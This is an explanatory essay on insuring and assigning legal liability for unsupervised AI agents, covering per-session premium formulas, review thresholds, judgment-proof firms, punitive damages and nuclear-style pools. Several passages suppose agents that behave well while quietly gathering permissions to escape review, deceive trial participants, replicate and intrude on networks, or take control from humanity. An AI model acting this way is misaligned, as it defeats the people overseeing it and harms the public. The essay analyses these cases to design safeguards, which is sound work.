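Hinton reports that another company, Harbor, has raised $10 million to use software to monitor every agent a customer runs and block bad actions before they happen, and to insure the remaining risk. Because Harbor would lose money when its monitoring failed, it would have a stronger reason to make the monitoring work than a deployer that only needs to show a regulator a log of approvals.

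*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that insurers should require good risk management for full cover, as cyber insurers do with security. The practices it lists include documentation, bias tests, simulated attacks, monitoring and incident response plans. A company could do all of this and still let its agent run without a person watching.

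### A price for each session

Most of these policies cover a company for a year. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each session separately. A session consists of one customer, one task and the trace, a record of everything the agent did. The same model can be harmless in a test environment, expensive when it changes a live database and disastrous when it moves a bank's money, so an insurer can't infer much about the likely loss from the model's name.

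The method sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting, and scores it on five features. It uses fixed rules instead of another AI model, so that a customer or a claims adjuster can check the result.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Irreversibility (α) | How hard the action is to undo |
| Reach (β) | How many files, records or services it affects |
| Uncertainty (γ) | How unsure the agent is, for example whether it would choose the same action again |
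| Timing (δ) | When the action comes in the task |
| Attribution (ε) | How clearly the logs would tie a loss to the action |

Reading a file scores 0 for irreversibility. Editing a file that has saved versions scores 0.1, sending an email 0.8, completing a payment 0.9 and permanently deleting something 1. For coding work, the risk score of an action is

α × (0.35 × s(β) + 0.25 × γ + 0.15 × δ + 0.25 × ε),

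where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Other kinds of work use different weights.

The risk score multiplies every other factor by irreversibility, which is zero for actions that only read data, so these actions always score zero. This is a weakness where privacy matters, because an agent that opens medical records it should not see adds nothing to the score until it sends them somewhere or changes something. Yet about 93% of the 10,037 public cyber incidents that Xu and colleagues examined involved the exposure of private data or secrets.

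The session's score is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst fifth of the actions, so that many safe steps cannot hide one dangerous step. A second formula turns this score into a probability of failure. The premium is then

1.05 × expected claim + 0.3 × average claim in the worst 5% of cases + $50.

The 5% loading allows for error and profit, the charge for the worst cases helps the insurer survive a bad year, and the $50 pays for administration.

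**Example – Insuring a database migration**

Xu and colleagues work through a session in which an agent repairs code and then runs a migration on a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test something, and score zero. Editing the code scores 0.081. The migration scores 0.621 because it overwrites live records without a trial run. A failure would cost about $29,200.

1. The session's score is 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290.
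2. The probability of failure is s(6 × 0.290 − 3), or 22.1%.
3. The expected loss is 22.1% of $29,200, or $6,453.
4. Xu and colleagues put the average loss in the worst 5% of cases at $18,327.
5. The premium is 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324.

The calculation departs from the method's definitions in two places. First, the worst fifth of ten actions is two actions, but step 1 uses only the migration. Averaging the two actions would lower the probability of failure to about 13%. Second, if failures happen in more than 5% of cases, the worst 5% are all failures, so the average loss there should be at least $29,200. The two errors nearly cancel out, and correcting both gives a premium of at least about $12,800.

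### When a person steps in

Few companies would pay $12,324 to insure one session against a loss of $29,200. Xu and colleagues propose that the insurer prevent some losses as well as pay for them. Before each risky action, their system can let the agent continue, ask a person to review the action, run it in an isolated copy of the environment, or stop it. The system asks for a review only when it expects the review to reduce claims by more than the review costs.

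Xu and colleagues assume that an engineer's review costs $80. A review before the migration is therefore worthwhile if it prevents just over 1% of the $6,453 expected loss. Even a reviewer no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would reduce the expected loss by about $880. Reviewing the eight harmless actions would save nothing, so the engineer gets one or two requests instead of ten and is more likely to read them.

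This rule keeps a person involved where a mistake is expensive and easy to recognise in advance. It does little for a research task whose cost forecast leads a company to build the wrong factory. Saving the forecast scores 0.1 for irreversibility because anyone can restore an earlier version of the file, but that score doesn't count the money the company then spends on the factory and can't recover.

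### How well the method works

Xu and colleagues first tested the prices on 25,000 simulated sessions. When every customer paid the same price, the average pricing error was $17,700. Basing the price on the record of actions and the customer's circumstances cut the error to $569. A flat price also made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 a session, while financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers would leave, and the insurer would have to keep raising the price for those who stayed.

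The simulation made the task much easier than real pricing. It gave each session a hidden probability of failure and generated most of the action scores from that probability, with a little random noise, and the method then estimated the probability from the scores. On 5,000 real coding sessions, the scores predicted failure much less accurately. Given one failed session and one successful one, the method rated the failed session as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network.

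They then applied different review rules to 1,000 real records from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent sessions.

| When review happens | Sessions reviewed | Average of the worst 5% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Whenever the agent deletes, pays or changes a database | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| When a panel of AI reviewers recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| When the avoided claim exceeds the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |

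In this test, the last rule cut the worst losses by 72% with the fewest reviews, but nobody stopped an agent or prevented a real loss. Xu and colleagues assumed how much of the loss a review would prevent, and calculated the losses from rules instead of real insurance claims. Most of the records come from coding, and only 41 are in the financial category, where losses are largest. The result supports choosing reviews by their expected value, but the reduction could be very different with real reviewers.

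In a separate check, an expert accepted the labels on 295 of 300 records without changes, though the expert started from suggested labels, which makes agreement more likely. In the audit, the reasoning behind the estimated loss was fully endorsed in 54% of cases and partly endorsed in the rest. This suggests the labels are sensible, but not that the dollar amounts are right.

Accurate prices may still be too low to keep the insurer in business. In another simulation, premiums with the 0.3 charge for the worst cases covered the insurer's claims and administration in only 24% of trials, without counting outside capital or reinsurance. Raising the charge to 1.0 increased the share to 80%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. For the database migration, the higher charge would raise the premium to about $25,150, or 86% of the possible loss.

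### Why an unrestricted agent cannot be insured as such

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can cover an agent only in a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. An agent that can do anything on a company's computers might book flights one day and rewrite the payroll system the next, so it does not produce comparable records.

They support this with a theorem about how many past sessions an insurer needs before pricing by the record reliably beats charging everyone the same. Leaving out some technical factors, the number grows in proportion to

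d / Δ²,

where d is the number of features the insurer has to consider and Δ is how much the record could improve the price. A defined role limits d to at most the number of features per action multiplied by the maximum number of actions. With five features and 200 actions, d is at most 1,000. With 2,000 actions, it is at most 10,000, so an insurer may need ten times as many past sessions to price the longer task. For an agent with no defined role, d has no fixed limit.

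An insurer could compress the records of a general-purpose agent into a manageable set of features, but Xu and colleagues say this would not make a workable contract. A claims adjuster could not check why the insurer put a session in a particular price band, and the customer could not tell which activities the premium covered. The method also excludes open-ended exploration, agents that improve themselves and agents that create new goals while they work.

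If insurers adopted this condition, companies that wanted cover would have to restrict what their agents can do. That would limit the damage from a mistake, but the agent could still work unsupervised within its role.

### Failures that do not average out

Insurance works because one customer's bad luck usually has nothing to do with another's. With enough customers, the average claim becomes predictable. This fails when one cause harms everyone at once, the danger that insurers call accumulation risk. Suppose a shared fault occurs with probability q in a year. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim does not fall to zero but settles at

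q × (1 − q) × (average claim with the fault − average claim without it)².

Suppose customers claim an average of $100 in a normal year, but each year there is a 1% chance that a bad model update costs every customer $50,000. The expected claim per customer is about $600 a year, and the standard deviation of the average claim is nearly $5,000, whether the insurer has ten thousand customers or ten million. Signing up more customers increases the insurer's total loss in a bad year without making the average claim more predictable.

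Trout and colleagues report that three model providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of business deployments. A flaw at any of them could reach thousands of policyholders within hours. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Many application developers keep a second provider ready, but this helps more when a model goes offline than when it keeps running and gives bad answers that nobody notices.

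Other causes could produce many claims at once. A court ruling could make thousands of companies liable for something they all do. Agents from different companies could react to one another's mistakes, as trading programs have done in market crashes. Trout and colleagues expect that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures between agents full-time.

For now, insurers manage accumulation risk by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. That exclusion can leave a deployer covered for setting up its agent badly but not for facts the model invents. Telling a setup error from a model failure may require running the same instructions again on the model alone, so the outcome of a claim can depend on how good the deployer's logs are.

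An unsupervised agent can also repeat one mistake many times before anyone notices. If it makes the same $50,000 error for 200 clients, the losses total $10 million. If the insurer can treat the errors as one event, a policy with a limit of $2 million per event would cover only $2 million of that. Trout and colleagues want policies to specify in advance which AI errors count as related. A deployer that knows it would bear the other $8 million has a reason to check the agent's work often enough to catch a repeated error.

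### Charging for agency itself

Xu and colleagues price what an agent does. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest charging for how strongly it acts on its own. They treat agency as separate from intelligence and divide it into three parts:

- **Preference rigidity:** how consistently the agent keeps the same preferences from one task to another
- **Independent operation:** how far it proceeds without asking a person
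- **Goal persistence:** how much it keeps pursuing a goal after setbacks.

Boddy and Joseph would measure these properties with probes, simple formulas trained to detect a property in a model's internal activity. Software could then adjust that activity to strengthen or weaken each property. Earlier researchers did something similar with a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and wealth. Boddy and Joseph present no experiment on agency and say their approach still needs testing. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which an insurer would usually have to get from the developer.

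Suppose two agents carry out the same migration with the same actions, but if a problem had come up, one would have stopped to ask and the other would have continued without asking. Under Xu's method, the premium could be the same for both. Boddy and Joseph's premium would be higher for the second agent, so it would discourage unsupervised operation more directly.

Competition between insurers would make this surcharge hard to sustain. If both agents cause $100 of claims a year and one insurer charges $150 for the more independent agent, a rival can offer $110 and take the customer. The surcharge would last only if the more independent agent caused more claims, or if a regulator required every insurer to charge it. Boddy and Joseph suggest that regulators could require companies to disclose risks and carry a minimum amount of insurance, but neither rule would stop the rival from charging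 less.

Of the three measures, goal persistence is the most closely related to the concern about distant goals, but it does not measure how distant a goal is. An agent can be very persistent in pursuing a short-term goal, such as finding a cheap flight this afternoon.

### An agent with a clean record

Premiums based on claims, tests or recorded actions depend on what an agent has already done, so an agent that has caused no losses is cheap to insure, whatever its goals are.

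A hypothetical agent is trying to maximise its owner's market share ten years from now by any means available. For the first five years, it answers customers politely and pays the right invoices, but it also collects logins and permissions that it could misuse later. Nobody makes a claim. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, an insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate for this kind of work is below about 0.03%, so it lowers the premium. That estimate may be correct for answering customers and paying invoices, but it is weak evidence of what the agent will do once it has enough access to act against people's wishes and succeed.

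The clean record can also lead the agent to skip review. Suppose an $80 review before the database migration would prevent half of all failures. The review is worth its cost only while the estimated probability of failure is above about 0.55%. If years of good results persuade the insurer that the probability is lower than that, the agent proceeds without review. An agent with a harmful aim would therefore get less supervision by behaving well.

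For most agents, a clean record is still good evidence of low risk. Ordinary losses come mainly from mistakes, so a company whose agent rarely makes them should pay less. Xu's method also scores the action the agent is about to take, so it could still flag a very large payment by an agent with a perfect history. But an agent could gain as much power through many small steps, such as copying a file, opening an account or obtaining a slightly wider permission. Each step might be easy to undo and cheap to insure. Xu and colleagues would refuse to price an agent that creates its own goals, but an insurer would first have to discover that the agent was doing so, and the agent's claims record wouldn't show this.

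The insurer would also save little by looking harder for such an agent. If its policy pays at most $50 million, it loses the same amount whether the agent does $50 million of harm or $50 billion.

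## Losses too large for any company to pay

The company that runs an agent also reaches a point where its losses stop growing, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled what this does to incentives. A party is judgment-proof if its assets and liability insurance together cannot cover what it legally owes. In the model, a company chooses the level of care that minimises

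cost of care + probability of an accident × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller).

A developer with $10 billion in assets that risks $1 trillion of harm takes only as much care as if the harm were $10 billion. The other 99% falls on the victims and does not affect its decisions about safety. If the accident also destroys the courts, nobody can collect even the $10 billion, and liability does not deter the developer at all.

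Losses on this scale have happened before. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

**Example – A $100 million precaution**

A developer has $10 billion. Each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its unsupervised agents cause $1 trillion of harm. Supervision would cost $100 million a year and halve that chance.

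Supervision would cost $100 million a year and prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year. But it would cut the developer's expected payments by only $5 million, so the developer doesn't supervise.

Under strict liability, this developer would need $200 billion of assets before supervision paid for itself. Under negligence, it would need only $100 billion, because taking reasonable care would end its liability altogether. Shavell therefore preferred negligence when the party causing harm has limited assets. This advantage disappears if the court cannot tell what reasonable care required, which is a serious problem with AI.

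A government can also require companies to have enough assets or insurance before they operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to increase care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to reduce it when they cannot. Such requirements can also keep out companies that have little money but would do more good than harm.

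Insurance also covers only limited losses. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a legal scholar, puts the largest existing policies at around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. The AI liability policies on sale cover at most $50 million.

### Companies run by agents

A company that exists only to run an agent may have almost nothing to lose, while a large developer has billions. In 2015, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how someone could register a limited liability company in the United States, sign an agreement that the company will do whatever an AI system decides, and then withdraw, leaving it without an owner. Some places forbid companies without owners, but the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued that a network of companies owning one another could largely get around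 such rules.

The founder does not have to disappear to benefit. Limited liability already means that owners normally lose only what they put in.

**Example – One hundred small companies**

A founder has $2 million and 100 agents. Each agent earns $10,000 a year and has a 1% chance of doing $5 million of harm.

Suppose one company holds the $2 million and runs all the agents. Each year it earns $1 million and has a 63% chance of at least one accident, which would take the full $2 million. Accidents therefore cost it about $1.27 million a year on average, which is more than it earns.

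If the founder instead creates 100 companies with $20,000 each and withdraws the earnings as they arrive, there is one accident in an average year, and it costs the founder $20,000. The founder makes about $980,000 a year, and the victims recover $20,000 for $5 million of harm.

A court can sometimes make owners pay when they deliberately left a company without enough money, and victims can sue a founder for negligence. Both routes require finding the founder and showing which agent caused the harm. If the founder escapes liability, established companies with billions at stake have to compete with rivals that risk $20,000, which adds to the competitive pressure to drop supervision.

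Even finding the agent responsible can be difficult. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest say they stayed within their instructions.

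Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification for AI agents. "Thin" identification connects an agent's action to the person or company behind it, so that it is clear whom to sue. "Thick" identification sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with stable goals. They want thick identification so that the law can also penalise agents directly, because owners will not be able to control everything their agents do. Penalising one copy of an agent is useless if that copy shut down months ago or another copy caused the harm.

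Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run but identifiable people must own. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. Each of its legal acts would have to carry a digital certificate, and its managing agent could give other agents limited permissions. Because agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, Arbel and colleagues expect managing agents to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Badly run A-corps would go broke. The survivors would take care to avoid damages, since paying them would use up resources they need.

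This reasoning works best for agents that want resources for the long term, which are also the agents most likely to accumulate power. An agent that only wants to finish a short task may not care whether its company later goes bankrupt.

The A-corp would make it harder for people to use an untraceable agent to avoid liability. But an A-corp with $20,000 is as judgment-proof as any other company with $20,000, unless its owners are also liable. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners responsible for harm the owners could reasonably have prevented. Unless A-corps had to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance, the proposal could make unsupervised operation more profitable by giving companies without human managers a recognised legal form. Delaware, where many US companies are registered, currently requires directors to be human.

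### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil wants to charge companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In the AXRP interview, he describes a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $80 billion, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. The developer's managers would die too, but their deaths are a tiny part of that loss.

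Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, combines three measures:

- strict liability for training and deploying AI systems that are hard to predict or control
- punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation, for accidents that suggest a risk of something much worse
- compulsory insurance that increases with the system's dangerous capabilities.

Weil wants strict liability because the negligence test is too narrow. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would not normally find a developer negligent just for deploying a powerful system, and a victim could struggle to name a precaution that would have made the system safe. US law already applies strict liability to activities classed as abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the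 examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

Weil would use punitive damages to cover harm for which victims could never collect compensation. Suppose an agent has to run a clinical trial for a risky drug and cannot find enough volunteers. Instead of telling its supervisors, it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and some become ill. The patients can sue for their injuries. But the developer probably could not have been sure beforehand that its system's misbehavior would be so limited, so Weil would also make the developer pay for the worse outcomes it risked.

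Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, calculates the punitive damages for one victim as

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to pay. C_P is the victim's compensation, and C_T is the total compensation the developer could expect to owe. E_P measures how closely the victim's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of E_P over all injuries for which victims can collect.

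**Example – A $10 million warning accident**

Each year, a developer's agents have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident of a related kind.

1. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 trillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $1 million a year, so N is $1 million.
2. The expected compensation is 1% of $10 million, so C_T is $100,000.
3. There is only one kind of accident, so E_P / E_A is 1.
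4. The punitive damages are $1 million × ($10 million ÷ $100,000) = $100 million.

The developer pays $110 million if the accident happens. The punitive part costs it an average of $1 million a year, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe.

The method does what Weil intends only if C_T is the expected harm. Weil's post also describes C_T as the harm that the system has actually done, which would be $10 million here. The punitive damages would then be only $1 million. Since the developer would pay them in one year out of 100, they would average $10,000 a year, a hundredth of the catastrophic risk.

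These damages depend on the harm a company risked, whereas California's demand for OpenAI's profits depends on what the company gained. The Hugging Face break-in resembles the accidents Weil has in mind, because it did little measurable damage but showed that hundreds of agents could work together to attack another company.

### Limits on punitive damages in US law

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer might owe none. Weil says that courts cannot easily drop this requirement for AI alone and are unlikely to drop it for everyone. State legislatures could drop it, but when they change liability, they nearly always reduce it.

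The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The award in the example is ten times the compensation, at the edge of what a court might allow. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the punitive damages would be $1 billion, or 100 times the compensation.

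The Court has sometimes considered harm that almost happened. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages in a case with $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be outside it. Weil hopes a statute could help by giving developers fair warning. That would meet one of the Court's concerns, but perhaps not its concern about punishing harm to others.

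Wrongful death law also affects the calculation of N. In almost every state, relatives can sue for their own losses when someone dies, but nobody can recover the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that if courts applied this rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. He doubts that a court would do so, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

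### Estimating a one-in-a-million chance

A jury would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Experts disagree widely about AI risk in general. Friedman reports a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event, while a tenth gave at least 25%. Estimates for a single system could differ even more. If the developer's expert says one in 10 million and the victim's expert says one in 10,000, the punitive damages in the example could range from $10 million to $10 billion.

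Weil proposes testing the system to estimate whether it could cause a particular catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before deployment. The accident can suggest which dangers to examine, but it should not raise the estimate.

An earlier proposal by the economist Robin Hanson would give juries less discretion by setting punitive damages with a fixed formula. Damages would rise with the number of items the accident matched on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula arbitrary, partly because an item such as self-improvement is a matter of degree.

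Weil also argues that juries only need to be right on average, not in every case, because a developer decides how careful to be before it knows which jury it will face. This argument is less convincing for very large awards. If half of juries award nothing and half award $20 billion, the average award is $10 billion. But a developer with only $10 billion expects to pay $5 billion on average, because it can pay only half of the larger award.

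Weil's better argument is that regulators face a harder version of the same problem, because they need to know which precautions would reduce the risk as well as how large it is. A liability rule leaves the precautions to the developer. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability addresses the main problem directly.

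### Catastrophes without warning accidents

Weil's method needs smaller accidents that are much more likely than the catastrophe. If there is only one kind of warning accident, the punitive damages equal

harm from the catastrophe × (chance of catastrophe ÷ chance of a warning accident).

If a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in losses, a developer with $10 billion can pay the punitive damages for a warning accident only if such accidents are at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. In the example they are 10,000 times as likely. But if the yearly chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000, warning accidents would be only ten times as likely, and the punitive damages would be $100 billion. The developer would again be judgment-proof, in the case where deterrence matters most.

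Some dangerous systems may produce no warning accidents, like an agent that keeps a clean record until it has enough power to succeed. Weil acknowledges that his method works poorly if developers expect few warnings. He replies that the expectation of paying for an accident can be enough even if none happens, and that a system with slightly different properties might well reveal the danger. He accepts that other policies may be necessary for catastrophes without near misses.

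Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer could train its agents never to deceive patients in clinical trials but leave their general willingness to deceive people unchanged. Weil addresses this with the factor E_P, which reduces the award for accidents that companies can prevent without reducing the larger risk, but a jury would have to be able to identify those accidents.

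Compulsory insurance depends less on warning accidents than the rest of the proposal does. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could deploy it only if an insurer agreed to cover that amount. Weil sees this as a safeguard against developers who do not believe in catastrophic risk, since an insurer has its own money at stake. He would start with a low limit on what counts as insurable and raise it when a developer proved that it could buy more coverage. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, only harm above that amount would count toward punitive damages.

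### How the United States insures nuclear power

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get private companies to build reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the law makes reactor owners pay for harm to the public, up to a limit, even if another company's equipment failed. After a severe release of radiation, the owners must also give up most of their legal defences.

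| Source of money after an accident | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| A charge on every large reactor in the country | Up to $158 million each, or about $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| A surcharge on the same reactors | Up to 5%, or about $750 million |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides |

*Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees* (2026), in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), still listed the insurance and the $158 million charge at these levels in August 2026. The country has 94 licensed reactors, and the 95th contributor to the pool is a closed reactor in California.

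An owner pays the charge only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so full payment would take about seven years. The annual limit protects the other owners from sudden bankruptcy but makes some victims wait. Each owner must prove every year that it can pay, for example with a bond or a letter of credit. If an owner does not pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can pay on its behalf, claim its property and suspend its licence.

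So far the first layer has always been enough. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they eventually paid about $71 million of the $140 million available at the time.

Losses from a worse accident could exceed all the layers of coverage. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the US would be limited to $47.8 billion. The law does not specify where money above that limit would come from.

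### A restraint or a subsidy?

Critics call the limit a subsidy because the owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get money faster and with more certainty than they would from an ordinary lawsuit. The two sides are comparing the law with different alternatives. The law is clearly a subsidy compared with a system in which owners could pay for everything, but it provides much more compensation than victims would get from an owner that has $2 billion and goes bankrupt.

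The law still does little to make an individual owner careful about a very large accident. After the insurance ran out, an owner with one reactor would pay at most about $166 million, the same as any other owner of one reactor, however safe. Without the law, the owner of the reactor that failed could lose everything it had. An accident could also destroy the owner's plant, but that would be true under any liability rule.

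Safety therefore depends mostly on licensing and inspection, as Weil also says. He exaggerates when he says regulation has made it impossible to build a nuclear plant in the United States. Two new reactors started commercial operation in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, though after long delays and large cost overruns. Liability does not seem to have led many owners to close reactors. Of the 13 reactors that closed between 2013 and 2022, seven could not compete on price, three needed expensive repairs and three closed under agreements with state regulators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

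The Price-Anderson Act has made it possible for companies to run nuclear plants despite the risk, and licence conditions have limited how the plants are run. A similar law for AI, without similar licence conditions, would make unsupervised agents more attractive to developers and their investors.

In the nuclear system, the amount of compulsory cover also increases with danger. For reactors too small for the full system, the required amount is $185 per kilowatt of heat, multiplied by up to 2 if many people live nearby, with a minimum of $4.5 million and a maximum of $74 million. Weil's insurance requirement would need a similar formula, but there is no agreed unit for measuring an agent's dangerous capabilities. Ordinary US insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them, but no such system covers the AI losses that some insurers now exclude.

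### Shared liability and government backstops for AI

Friedman proposes that if one AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, as estimated from measures such as computing power and AI revenue, whereas the Price-Anderson Act charges every large nuclear reactor equally. Developers would then have a reason to watch their rivals, share safety tools and agree on minimum precautions.

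Friedman would charge the other developers only after the developer responsible has paid everything it can. This is his main answer to the objection that a developer would take more risks if its rivals covered the losses. He adds that companies unable to pay for the harm they cause already pass those losses on to the public, and that rivals can at least resist.

Five developers with $10 billion each could still pay only 5% of a $1 trillion loss. A large enough catastrophe could bankrupt the careful developers along with the careless one, unless the law limited their yearly payments as the Price-Anderson Act does. Companies that watch one another can also agree to hide problems, since each would lose money if a rival's accident became public.

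*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the insurance blueprint by Trout and colleagues, recommends preparing several sources of money for catastrophes. They suggest an insurer owned jointly by the leading developers, special liability laws, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. They also suggest a government backstop, in which the state promises to pay losses above a certain level. They warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew their cover. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

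A government backstop would help the economy recover, but it would also make risk-taking less costly for developers. The government could charge them for the backstop in advance, with higher fees for unsupervised agents. To set those fees, it would need the same estimates of catastrophic risk that juries would need under Weil's proposal. The US Department of Energy uses another method for the contractors that run its nuclear facilities. It covers their liability for accidents but can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees can face criminal penalties for deliberate violations.

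### What each design does to the profit from unsupervised agents

The warning-accident example can show how much a company would pay under each design for dropping supervision. If supervision would prevent both the $10 million accident and the $1 trillion catastrophe, dropping it causes an average of $1.1 million of harm a year.

| Design | Average yearly cost to the company of dropping supervision |
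|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, agent-run company with $20,000 | $200 |
| Ordinary liability, company with $10 billion | $110,000 |
| Compulsory $10 billion policy, priced by risk | $110,000 |
| Nuclear-style pool, with site insurance priced by risk | About $101,000 |
| Friedman's shared liability, company with $10 billion | $110,000 |
| Weil's punitive damages, company with $10 billion | About $1.1 million |

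Compulsory insurance makes the largest difference to the agent-run company, which could otherwise avoid nearly all of the cost because it has no money. For the company with $10 billion, only Weil's punitive damages add much to the cost. If dropping supervision saved that company $500,000 a year, it would keep supervising under Weil's proposal and stop under the others. Friedman's rule also adds pressure from rivals, which the table does not count. In the nuclear-style pool, the cost would fall to about $200 if every company paid the same premium for its site insurance.

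A company that could save $20 million a year by dropping supervision would do so under all of these designs. It would keep supervision under Weil's proposal only if the yearly chance of catastrophe were about one in 50,000 or higher. At that threshold, the punitive damages for a $10 million accident would be about $2 billion, or 200 times the compensation, and a US court would probably reduce them.

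A regulator could instead require insurance for the full $1 trillion. No insurer sells such a policy, so the company could not legally run the agents, however much money they would save. The regulator would in effect be deciding whether to allow unsupervised operation.

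## What counts as a deliberate effort to prevent autonomous AI

Weil designed his punitive damages to prevent a catastrophe, while a bank that blocks AI agents is trying to avoid fraud losses. Both measures would make unsupervised operation less profitable, but only Weil's is plainly an attempt to prevent dangerous AI. This difference matters because the competition argument commonly concludes that companies will end up with autonomous AI pursuing distant goals unless people make a deliberate effort to prevent it. If rules like the bank's turn out to be enough to prevent it, that conclusion is false unless such rules count as a deliberate effort.

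### How researchers state the condition

In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that today's methods of building AI would probably lead to disaster by default. He assumes that powerful AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's, and that companies race to build it "without specific attempts to prevent the problems I discuss". He starts from this assumption to work out where things are heading and what a countermeasure would have to achieve, and planned to relax it in later essays. But he also sees a risk that it will turn out to be roughly true, because the dangers may not be obvious and the commercial pressure could be enormous.

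His colleague Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, described the default in more detail. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains a model by trial and error on many kinds of work, mostly rewarding it for results that human judges like. Cotra argues that AI systems would more likely than not take control from humanity if three assumptions hold:

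- Companies keep building the most powerful models they can.
- This kind of training is enough to produce models that can do advanced science on their own.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take "only the most basic and obvious actions" against a takeover.

Cotra does not claim that companies will behave this way. Conversations about takeover often turned into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, so Cotra set that question aside to work out what would happen if people did very little.

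The third assumption includes a lot of ordinary caution. Cotra expects companies to stop their models from producing offensive speech or deleting a customer's code, because nobody could sell a model that did these things. Cotra's default scenario therefore already includes much of the care that liability and insurance encourage.

*Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar assumption. It assumes "no further special action" to reduce existential risk ("x-risk"), such as human extinction. It explains that the assumption is meant to inform decisions about such action, not because inaction is likely. Its default scenario also includes law, as in its example of an AI system that pursues a company's revenue with no regard for ethics beyond "laws that are still too expensive to break".

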